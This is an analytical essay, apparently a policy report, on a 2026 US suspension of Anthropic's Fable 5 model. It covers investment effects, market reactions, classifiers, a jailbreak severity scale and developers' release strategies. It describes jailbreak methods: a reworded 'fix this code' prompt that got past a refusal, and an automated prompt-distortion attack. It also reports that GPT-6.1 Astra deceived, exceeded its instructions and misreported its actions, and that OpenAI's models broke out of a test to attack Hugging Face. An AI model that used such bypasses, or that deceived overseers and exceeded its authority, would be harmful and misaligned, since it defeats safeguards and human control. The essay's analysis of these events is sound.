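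Before 2026, few forecasters expected anything like the June order. In late 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* showed a 7% chance that the US would deny foreigners in general access to some generative AI through an API while allowing licences. In late 2025, Metaculus (2023) showed a 1.9% chance of any restriction on this kind of foreign access before 2026. These low figures were not wrong, because the deadline passed before Lutnick sent the letter. But the order came less than six months later, which shows that a new model can quickly make an old forecast useless.

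Forecasters may also have paid too little attention to informal pressure. On 17 June, Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* gave a 20% chance that OpenAI would do so by the end of the year because of US government demands. A week later, officials made their request over GPT-5.6. A request may not count as a demand, and the market had only four traders. Still, the government restricted a second company's model within days, without the kind of binding order that most of the other questions depended on.

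## What repeated suspensions would do to investment

A developer has to commit money to its next model long before it can know whether officials will suspend that model, and it can't recover the cost of training. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1980s and found that uncertainty can delay even projects that would make money on average.

In a 1983 article on investments that firms cannot undo, Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that a firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for better information, so the project has to cover its own cost and also make up for that lost chance. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, comparing an opportunity to invest to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something.

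### When it pays to wait

Suppose that a model costs 100 to build. It earns 150 if the government leaves it alone and 80 if the government suspends it. The developer can also wait until the government has announced its rule. The model then comes out later and earns only 130, but the developer builds it only if the rule allows it. If p is the chance of a suspension, the average profits are:

- building now: 150(1 − p) + 80p − 100 = 50 − 70p
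- waiting: (1 − p)(130 − 100) = 30 − 30p

| Chance of suspension | Average profit from building now | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 27 |
| 30% | 29 | 21 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 60% | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | −6 | 6 |

The developer should build now if the chance of a suspension is below 50% and wait if it is higher. Between 50% and about 71%, building now would still make a profit on average, but waiting would make more.

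The threshold is 50% because waiting costs the developer 20 in earnings if the model is allowed and saves it a loss of 20 if not. It would still be 50% if an allowed model earned more, such as 170 without a delay or 150 with one. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle", meaning that only the possible bad outcomes give a firm a reason to wait.

The decision to wait therefore depends heavily on how severe a suspension would be. If a suspended model earned 60 instead of 80, the developer should wait once the chance of suspension passed a third. If it earned 100 or more, waiting would never be better, because the developer would have no loss to avoid.

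The example also assumes that the developer loses the whole cost of building. But the developer can use the same chips and data centres for another model, so it mainly loses what it spent on training the suspended one. Suspensions of single models therefore threaten spending on training more than spending on data centres.

### How a race changes the result

Waiting becomes less attractive when rivals might release a similar model first. If competition cuts the earnings of a delayed model from 130 to 110, the developer should build at once if the chance of suspension is 67% or less. If a delayed model would earn 100 or less, waiting has no value, and the developer should build whenever it expects a profit, which in this example means when the chance of suspension is no more than 71%.

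There is probably around a 30% chance that the US will suspend a frontier model again within a year, and a lower chance that a suspension will affect any particular developer. At these odds, every developer in the race should build now. But competition could also lead them all to build when each would prefer that everyone waited, so continued spending would not prove that suspensions do no harm.

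Competing companies have less reason to hurry if officials suspend only the leading model, as they did in June. The company in second place can watch how officials treat the leader and learn the rules from the leader's suspension. Four days after the order, Roytburg (2026) interviewed David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, for *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Linthicum expected a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate over its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. He also predicted that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The settlement took another two weeks, and no second suspension has become public.

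### The cost of 18 days

A frontier model earns most while it is clearly better than its rivals. If that lead lasts 180 days, an 18-day suspension takes away a tenth of it. The June order arrived three days after Fable 5's launch, when the model was most distinctive, so it may have cost more than a tenth of the earnings from that lead.

Fable 5's lead may also have been much shorter than 180 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the better model, 86 days after Fable 5. The table applies an 18-day suspension, starting on the fourth day, to the example model that would otherwise earn 150, on the assumption that all earnings come during the lead.

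| Length of lead | Earnings spread evenly | Earnings falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 10% lost, 135 left | 19% lost, 122 left |
| 86 days | 21% lost, 119 left | 36% lost, 96 left |

Only the last case leaves the developer with less than the 100 it spent. One suspension as short as June's would therefore rarely make a developer regret building a model, but two or three during the same lead, or one longer suspension, easily could. With a 180-day lead and falling earnings, the developer would lose money if the model were suspended for more than about five weeks, which is less than the 45 days a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act.

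Because leads are short, a developer that postponed a model by two months to learn the rules might also find that a rival had already overtaken it. Frequent suspensions might then cause developers to abandon some models, because neither building nor waiting would be profitable.

These figures leave out revenue from customers who switched to older models in June, and the disruption that continued after the order ended. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) for its new models and $25 for its older Opus line, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who switched to Opus and used it just as much therefore still brought in half the revenue. After the order ended, Anthropic limited customers to half their normal weekly use of Fable 5 until 7 July, according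 to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### What investors did in June

Anthropic had no listed shares in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that its most recent valuation was $965 billion, set in a late-May funding round that raised $65 billion. The only prices that could respond directly to the order were those of perpetual futures, contracts that let traders bet on the company's value without owning any of it.

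One of these contracts fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). It had traded above $1,800 in the days after Fable 5's launch, so it had probably lost more before 13 June than it did that day. Traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, which is tiny for a company worth almost a trillion dollars.

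The contracts also cannot show whether the price recovered when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. TokenPost reported that Ventuals, which ran the Anthropic contract, shut down during the suspension and settled all open positions. A new contract opened on the exchange Coinbase on 22 June and lost about 7% within a day, according to Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?* That fall could reflect the suspension, an opening price that was too high, or the general sell-off in technology shares that day.

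Earlier in the year, traders had reacted more strongly to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company's implied value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, or 14%, and recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The column suggested that it recovered because traders expected Anthropic to win in court and because the label seemed to cover only work on military contracts, not all business with military contractors. The courts have since split on the label.

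Listed technology shares barely reacted to the June order, despite some worry in the finance industry. In the Miami Herald column *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* (18 June), Goldman Sachs partner Bobby Molavi described frontier AI as becoming "state-supervised strategic infrastructure". Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities called the order an "obvious disruptive risk to the entire AI growth story". Any of three other developments could have hidden a small effect on share prices. Chip stocks had recovered from a fall early in the month, SpaceX had risen sharply after its listing, and a deal over the Iran war had encouraged investors to take risks.

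Technology shares fell on 22 June, during the suspension. Alphabet, Google's parent, dropped about 6% during the day. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* attributed the sell-off to worries about how much technology companies were spending on AI. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, also said he was leaving for Anthropic. The same day, shares in the memory-chip maker Micron rose 6.8% after it announced an agreement with Anthropic, according to Couto (2026), in *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps*. At least one supplier's investors therefore still saw Anthropic as a good customer while its best models were offline.

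The largest rise was in China. Shares in the company that owns the AI developer Zhipu climbed as much as 48% on Monday 15 June, Quartz (2026) reported, and the Miami Herald column put the day's gain at 33%. The suspension probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the gain it caused. Zhipu had announced a new open-source model within hours of the shutdown, banks had raised their estimates for Chinese developers, and the shares were recovering from a slump. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that they had closed on the Friday 45% below their May high, as investors waited for early backers to become free to sell. Even after a 33% gain, they were about 27% below that high.

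Suspensions could also send investment to companies outside the US government's reach. The Miami Herald column reported that shares in the French cloud company OVH were at their highest since 2023, and that the French developer Mistral was in talks that would almost double its valuation to €20 billion. But investors were already interested in European alternatives before June, and Mistral had raised only about $4 billion in total, compared with $161 billion for Anthropic.

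### A wider range of outcomes

A single price can hide a change in risk, so forecasts of several possible outcomes are useful. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted what Anthropic's market value would be 90 days after its listing, once before the order and again on 18 June. Its middle estimate rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion. FutureSearch attributed the rise to SpaceX's successful listing, which had made investors willing to pay more for large AI companies.

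The order mainly affected FutureSearch's forecast of the bad outcomes. Before the order, FutureSearch gave Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than $750 billion. Afterwards, it lowered that threshold to $627 billion. It also cut the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from 88% to 78%. When FutureSearch repeated the forecast after the controls ended, the threshold rose to about $720 billion, recovering roughly three-quarters of the drop.

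These estimates are one forecaster's judgement, not prices investors paid. They are still some of the best evidence available, because FutureSearch made them before and after the order and tried to separate the effect of SpaceX. FutureSearch hardly changed its forecast of Anthropic's revenue. It expected the damage to come mainly from disclosure, because Anthropic would have to explain in its share-offering documents that the government could switch off its main product. Regulators might then delay the listing to ask questions.

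### The warning in the prospectus

In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares, Anthropic described the June restrictions and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. It also cited Trump's February order to federal agencies and the Pentagon's label, and said these events could lead to material losses of revenue.

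Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also warned that its views on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". This resembles the view that officials singled the company out in June. Zhou (2026) noted in *The China Clause* a more general warning that tighter rules in the West could let rivals in less regulated places develop and grow faster.

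These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks another suspension is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they have good reason to include unlikely ones. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. A prospectus from OpenAI would be a useful comparison because it would show whether a developer that has never had a model suspended considers the risk worth describing.

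Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which the company sold on 18 November at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, or about 55% more than in May. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The shares opened the next day at $111.50. The listing came about four weeks earlier than the middle estimate FutureSearch made on 18 June.

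Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia also invested, joining other buyers in a separate $26 billion sale of shares at the same price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Their purchases suggest that the suspension did not deter companies that know the industry well. But these companies also sell Anthropic computing power or chips, so they have reasons to support it that other investors lack.

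Spending on data centres is a poorer guide to the effect of suspensions. Amazon's capital spending had already reached $44.2 billion in the first quarter, up 77% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety* (2026). Companies plan data centres years ahead and can use them for many models and customers, so this spending could keep growing even if the risk of suspensions made companies more cautious about particular models.

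Even the record listing does not prove that investors ignored the risk of suspensions, since they might have paid more without that risk. But a single suspension like June's should hardly matter to the price. If Anthropic faced a 30% chance each year of losing all its sales for 18 days, it would lose on average about 1.5% of its annual revenue (0.30 × 18/365). The true figure would be lower because the company could keep selling its other models. Estimates of Anthropic's value differ too much for anyone to detect a discount of 1% or 2%. Constantin noted that one research firm had valued the company at as little as $144 billion.

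### Rare shocks, known rules and arbitrary orders

Rare suspensions would do little to investment as long as they stayed short. Each would hurt one company, whose customers may move to a rival, so an investor with shares in several developers would lose less than one with shares only in the suspended company. Four 18-day suspensions a year would be far more serious. If they covered everything a developer sold, it would lose about a fifth of its annual revenue.

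A licensing rule could cost developers as much as the risk of suspension without making them wait. Suppose the chance of a suspension in the earlier example is 60%. Building now would bring an average profit of 8, but waiting would bring 12, so the developer would wait. Now suppose the government replaces this risk with a licence that always costs 42. The profit from building is still 8, but the developer builds at once because it would learn nothing by waiting. It earns 8 instead of an average of 12, but more models get built.

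Uncertainty delays investment most when investors expect the uncertainty to end soon. Dixit and Pindyck remarked that a government wanting more investment should perhaps avoid a long discussion of how to encourage it. The rival bills in Congress could cause such a delay, since a developer that expects a clear law next year has some reason to wait until it passes before investing.

If suspensions were arbitrary and never settled into a rule, waiting would not help a developer, because next year's decisions would be as unpredictable as this year's. The developer would have to accept lower average earnings or leave the business. It might also spend less on unusually capable models and more on assets with other uses, such as data centres. If suspensions depended on a company's relations with the White House, the developer would also have reason to invest in those relations.

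### Clear powers and the cost of capital

Some legal powers to block models could lower developers' cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors demand for their money. Investors demand more if they think officials might act unpredictably against the whole industry. Suppose a business earns 15 a year indefinitely. It is worth 150 to investors who want a 10% return, but only 125 to investors who want 12%. If a clear rule reduced its earnings by about 13%, to 13 a year, but brought the required return back to 10%, the business would be worth 130, which is more than the 125 it was worth at 12%.

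A power to block dangerous models might also protect investors from a much larger loss. Nolan reported a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Officials who stopped a dangerous model in time might prevent both such an incident and the harsher restrictions that would probably follow.

This argument depends on officials using the power predictably as well as on the law being clear. Officials with undisputed authority might suspend models more often than officials who fear losing in court. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act might make orders easier to defend in court without making them much easier to predict. Chris Wysopal of Veracode complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were making decisions. A public standard, a time limit and a right of appeal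 would reduce that uncertainty much more than a broader power would.

Clear rules could still favour the largest companies, because some compliance costs are the same whatever a developer's size. Suppose testing and paperwork cost 10 for each model. A large developer that spends 100 to earn 150 still makes 40, but a small one that spends 10 to earn 15 loses 5 instead of making 5, and gives up. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would spare most small developers, but not one that wanted to build a very large model.

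Leaving suspensions to officials' discretion probably favours large companies even more. Anthropic could send senior staff to Washington, rely on its other models for income during the shutdown, and raise $107.3 billion within five months of it. A start-up with one model would have no sales during a suspension but would still have to pay its staff and computing bills. Its investors would have to consider whether it could survive 18 days offline, even if they thought a suspension unlikely.

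## How developers would change their releases

A company that fears having a model offline for 18 days can try to avoid a suspension or prepare for one. The simplest preparation is to keep an older model running, as Anthropic did with its Opus line in June.

Giving a new model to a small group first also means that if officials object at that stage, the developer disappoints dozens of organisations instead of millions of people. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra this way. Anthropic also gave Mythos to its Glasswing partners two months before Fable 5 came out, but the order came anyway. A staged release tests the safeguards only if the first users get the same ones as the public, and the Glasswing partners had a version with fewer. They could learn what the model was capable of, but not how well Fable 5's classifiers would hold up.

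A separate version for vetted users didn't protect Anthropic either, since Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 along with Fable 5. It did speed up the return, because officials could approve a list of American institutions for Mythos 5 four days before lifting the controls. Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI called vetted access "actually the right model" for Mythos in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

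Anthropic and OpenAI also let the US government test new models before release, but other governments may be losing this access. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. If that continues, Anthropic will lose skilled testers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

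### Checking who the users are

A developer that verified nationality could have kept its American customers online in June. It would have needed to check passports or similar documents, since a user with a Boston internet address could be a French student.

Even an accurate check would let many foreign users through. Anthropic described Fable 5 as part of a service for hundreds of millions of users. If 200 million of them were foreign and the check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 200,000 people would have unlicensed access.

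Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have introduced nationality checks for ordinary users. Anthropic has instead expanded its programmes for verified professionals. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes one that loosens the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for accepted security teams, and says the company will extend it to Mythos. Such a programme verifies what an organisation does, so it would not by itself satisfy an order based on nationality.

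Nationality checks might even make suspensions more likely. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that when Amodei realised on 12 June that the order would take the models offline for everyone, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. An export control can achieve that goal only while the developer can't tell foreign users from American ones. Once the developer can, officials who want a model off the American market need another power. But officials who only want to shut out foreigners could do so without angering American customers, which would make an order politically easier.

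### The price of Fable 5's return

Soon after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. It divides requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a network by attacking it. Professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
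- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. Fable 5 blocks these only by mistake.

The safety margin consists largely of the third group. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model before the launch, so the suspension did not cause most of the refusals that annoyed users. According to CNAS, developers accept so many false alarms because they often have to block harmless requests to stop attacks as strong as the one Britain's institute developed in February. That automated attack adds random distortions to harmful prompts until some get past the safeguards, then gradually removes the distortions, using the success rate as a guide.

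Amazon's researchers used a much simpler method to get past Fable 5's refusal. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the model refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

The behaviour in the report is awkward to block because programmers constantly ask models to fix code. Anthropic trained a new classifier on it, and when a request triggers the classifier, Fable 5 now sends the request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Officials influenced how strict the classifier became. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that further fixes followed. CAISI also reportedly praised the safeguards, which is compatible with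 this account if its researchers thought them strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone would have an even chance of getting through within about 69 attempts. Anthropic says what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

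Customers noticed the difference within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable 5 had become worse and more restrictive with code. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to improve the classifier. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and having that request sent to Opus 4.8 too.

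Average figures hide how much more this affects some users than others. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK treated this as the false-alarm rate and reported far more false alarms in testing, where even the term "CVE", a label for publicly catalogued flaws, often triggered the fallback. Both accounts can be right. If security work makes up 6% of sessions and half of those trigger the classifier, the overall rate is only 3%, but a security team gets the fallback model in half of its sessions.

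An 18-day suspension takes away about 5% of a year's use. A classifier that diverted an extra 5% of sessions would take away as many Fable 5 sessions in a year as the suspension did. If it diverted an extra 1%, that would take about five years, much longer than a model usually stays at the frontier. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure for the increase. Diverted users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. The suspension was probably worse for the average customer, though the classifier may have been worse for security teams.

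The extra refusals outlasted the order but were not permanent. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber abilities.

Anthropic may have less freedom to loosen safeguards that officials have approved. If a change let Amazon's prompts work again, Lutnick could argue that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic moved quickly on biology, which was not part of the June dispute. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. However, Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a large cut was easier to make.

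Other developers might weaken their models to avoid a similar order. Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' open letter, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". His claim has turned out to be too strong, since Fable 5 still repairs code and both leading developers give vetted defenders more than they give the public, but independent programmers who haven't been vetted have more reason to worry.

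### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates findings from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The level depends on scores for the four criteria Anthropic proposed in June: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The score for ease of weaponization assumes that the attacker already knows the technique.

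A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scores will therefore fall as other models catch up.

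The table estimates how the June report would score on each side's description of it.

| Measure | Anthropic's description | The government's description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | At or near the maximum of 4: the bypass opened Mythos's cyber abilities |
| Breadth | Low: it let users review and fix code | High: it opened a wide range of abilities |
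| Ease of weaponization | Low: the prompt was simple, but the scripts took several manual steps | High: it gave access to a working cyber weapon |
| Discoverability | Zero while Amazon kept it confidential, high once "fix this code" was public | The same |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Almost all of the disagreement is over capability gain. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyber weapon is almost certainly serious. That is plausible if the bypass did let someone do this. Anthropic scored what Amazon's prompts had produced, whereas officials seem to have judged what more skilled users might produce with the same technique.

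Testers could settle this by using the technique to look for vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find. Anthropic says it would not want attackers to have a jailbreak that reliably found such vulnerabilities, so the two sides may agree on what would count as a serious result. The government has still not published its own tests from June.

Two details count against Anthropic. The company said the vulnerabilities were already known, but Moussouris wrote that the researchers had also planted new ones in fresh code. Anthropic's list also puts exploit development in the high-risk group, so the one exploit demonstration is hard to place entirely within the safety margin. But if weaker models did the same, neither detail shows that Anthropic's model added any capability.

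Officials could also use the power to raise a score to turn the defence's arguments against it. One reason the draft gives for raising a score is that the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because it was ordinary defensive work. An official could raise the level on the grounds that the behaviour cannot be fixed, while ignoring the argument that it was ordinary defensive work.

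### Who uses the scale

Anthropic and its partners are still drafting the scale, but the company already seems to be using some of the language. In its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". By early December there was no public sign that the US government or another developer had formally adopted the scale.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) supported the draft and urged other developers to join. Both authors work for AI safety research organisations, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. They noted that a developer has an incentive to understate a jailbreak's severity, because a serious one undermines its claims about how well its safeguards work. A shared scale makes understatement easier to spot only if someone other than the developer checks the score.

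CNAS proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and score it on universality, depth, danger and spread. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one question, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although a model that can complete a long attack alone is more dangerous than one that answers a single question.

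OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards, is developing another rival, which covers AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggested merging Anthropic's work with OWASP's, so that the companies don't own the standard others judge them by. Its author helped found the OWASP project, as did people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency.

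The newsletter also warned against relying on severity alone. Security teams have long ranked ordinary software flaws with a score called CVSS, which doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. The US government recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on that score. A jailbreak score has the same limitation, since a bypass is much more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

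A developer would gain most from a scale if officials tied their responses to it. CNAS suggested a range of responses, including repairing the jailbreak, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off public access. If Commerce promised to cut off public access only at the highest level, a developer could estimate its risk of a shutoff. But an official who applies a capability test has little reason to accept a scale that gives a rating of zero whenever a rival's model can do the same.

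### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

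The evidence that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to pre-empt a government suspension is weak. Jain did not give that reason, and no official is known to have asked for the cancellation. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a "critical" cyber rating, and OpenAI said the government had requested no changes. Export-control officials had worried about what users might do with a model, whereas OpenAI objected to what GPT-6.1 Astra did on its own.

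The attack on Hugging Face explains the decision better. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test in July. It says it held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a paused one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. A model that exceeded its authority and misreported its actions had faults that could lead to another such attack.

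The two companies' behaviour in August also counts against fear of suspension as the main motive. OpenAI paused some work on models days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If the June order had frightened developers into caution, Anthropic should have been the more cautious of the two, but OpenAI had just had the worse accident.

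A broader fear of public authorities may have played some part. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and hearings. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two other GPT-6 models the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Only internal records could show how much each consideration mattered.

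### Who would still report a flaw

Amazon's warning led to an order against a company in which it had invested billions. Other partners might therefore report flaws only to the developer, or avoid looking for them. Days after the suspension, Fortune (2026) could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

Rivals, by contrast, have an incentive to report jailbreaks to the government, since a report could take a competitor's best model offline. Officials may therefore receive too few reports from a developer's partners and too many from its competitors. CNAS proposed that a government body test each reported jailbreak on every leading model. This would weaken a rival's incentive to report, because its own model might fail too.

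Independent reviewers face a different risk. After Moussouris disputed the government's view of the Amazon report, the administration called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. A researcher who wants government work might decline to review the next report or keep quiet about the result.

Export law has hindered vulnerability reporting before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the text, wrote that its wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability reports too. Defenders won exemptions after years of negotiation.

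Developers may also be reluctant to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a danger could later help someone suing the company. The risk of suspension adds to that reluctance. Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, so a developer in its position has a reason to decide that a borderline jailbreak is not significant.

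The clearest change so far, though, is an improvement. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers about the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that this openness came from outside pressure, because Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons still requires secrecy. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made through the new channel. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, had no comparable channel in August.

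Government pressure seems to make a developer more willing to hear about the kind of flaw that got it into trouble. It is unknown whether people report more flaws as a result, because nobody has published counts from before and after June.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Frequent suspensions would give developers more reason to keep their best models internal, especially models that are mainly valuable for speeding up the company's own research. A developer can still use an unreleased model to write code and design the next one, and it doesn't risk losing customers if the model is suspended or having an outsider publish a jailbreak.

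However, developers already had reasons to hold models back before June. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because of its cyber abilities. Competition also pushes developers to release models, because an unreleased model earns nothing directly and training the next one costs billions. The releases of Astra in September and Fable 5.2 in November suggest that the leading companies still prefer to sell their strongest models, while reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted users.

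Internal use also carries risk. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers. On 7 August OpenAI said it would pause internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later said it monitors everything that Astra and similar models do internally, including their written reasoning, and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

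An export-control letter can also cover an unreleased model, because a foreign engineer who works with its weights may be receiving controlled technology. But officials have to know that the model exists. They learned of the Fable 5 bypass within two days of the launch because outsiders could try the model. If a model stayed inside the company, officials would depend on what the developer chose to tell them or on an employee willing to report it.

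## How customers would respond, and who would gain

Fable 5 had been out for three days when it went offline in June, so most businesses had little time to become dependent on it. The research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses for that reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about AI traffic during the suspension. Losing a model they had used for six months would hurt businesses much more.

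Some customers, such as Legion LegalTech, depended on Fable 5 anyway. Others may have moved to it by accident. Greenberg Traurig warned about software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. A company using such software could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost it on 12 June.

### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The blog post gives each company's share of OpenRouter's traffic in June.

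| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

According to the post, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, took Anthropic's lost share. The figures only partly support this. Anthropic lost 3.1 points after the week of the launch, but the four other Chinese developers lost 8.5, so most of Zhipu's gain may have come from them. The five Chinese developers' combined share was slightly smaller at the end of June than in the week of the order. The post's daily figures also imply that Zhipu started with between 1% and 2%, not zero, so it gained less than the table suggests.

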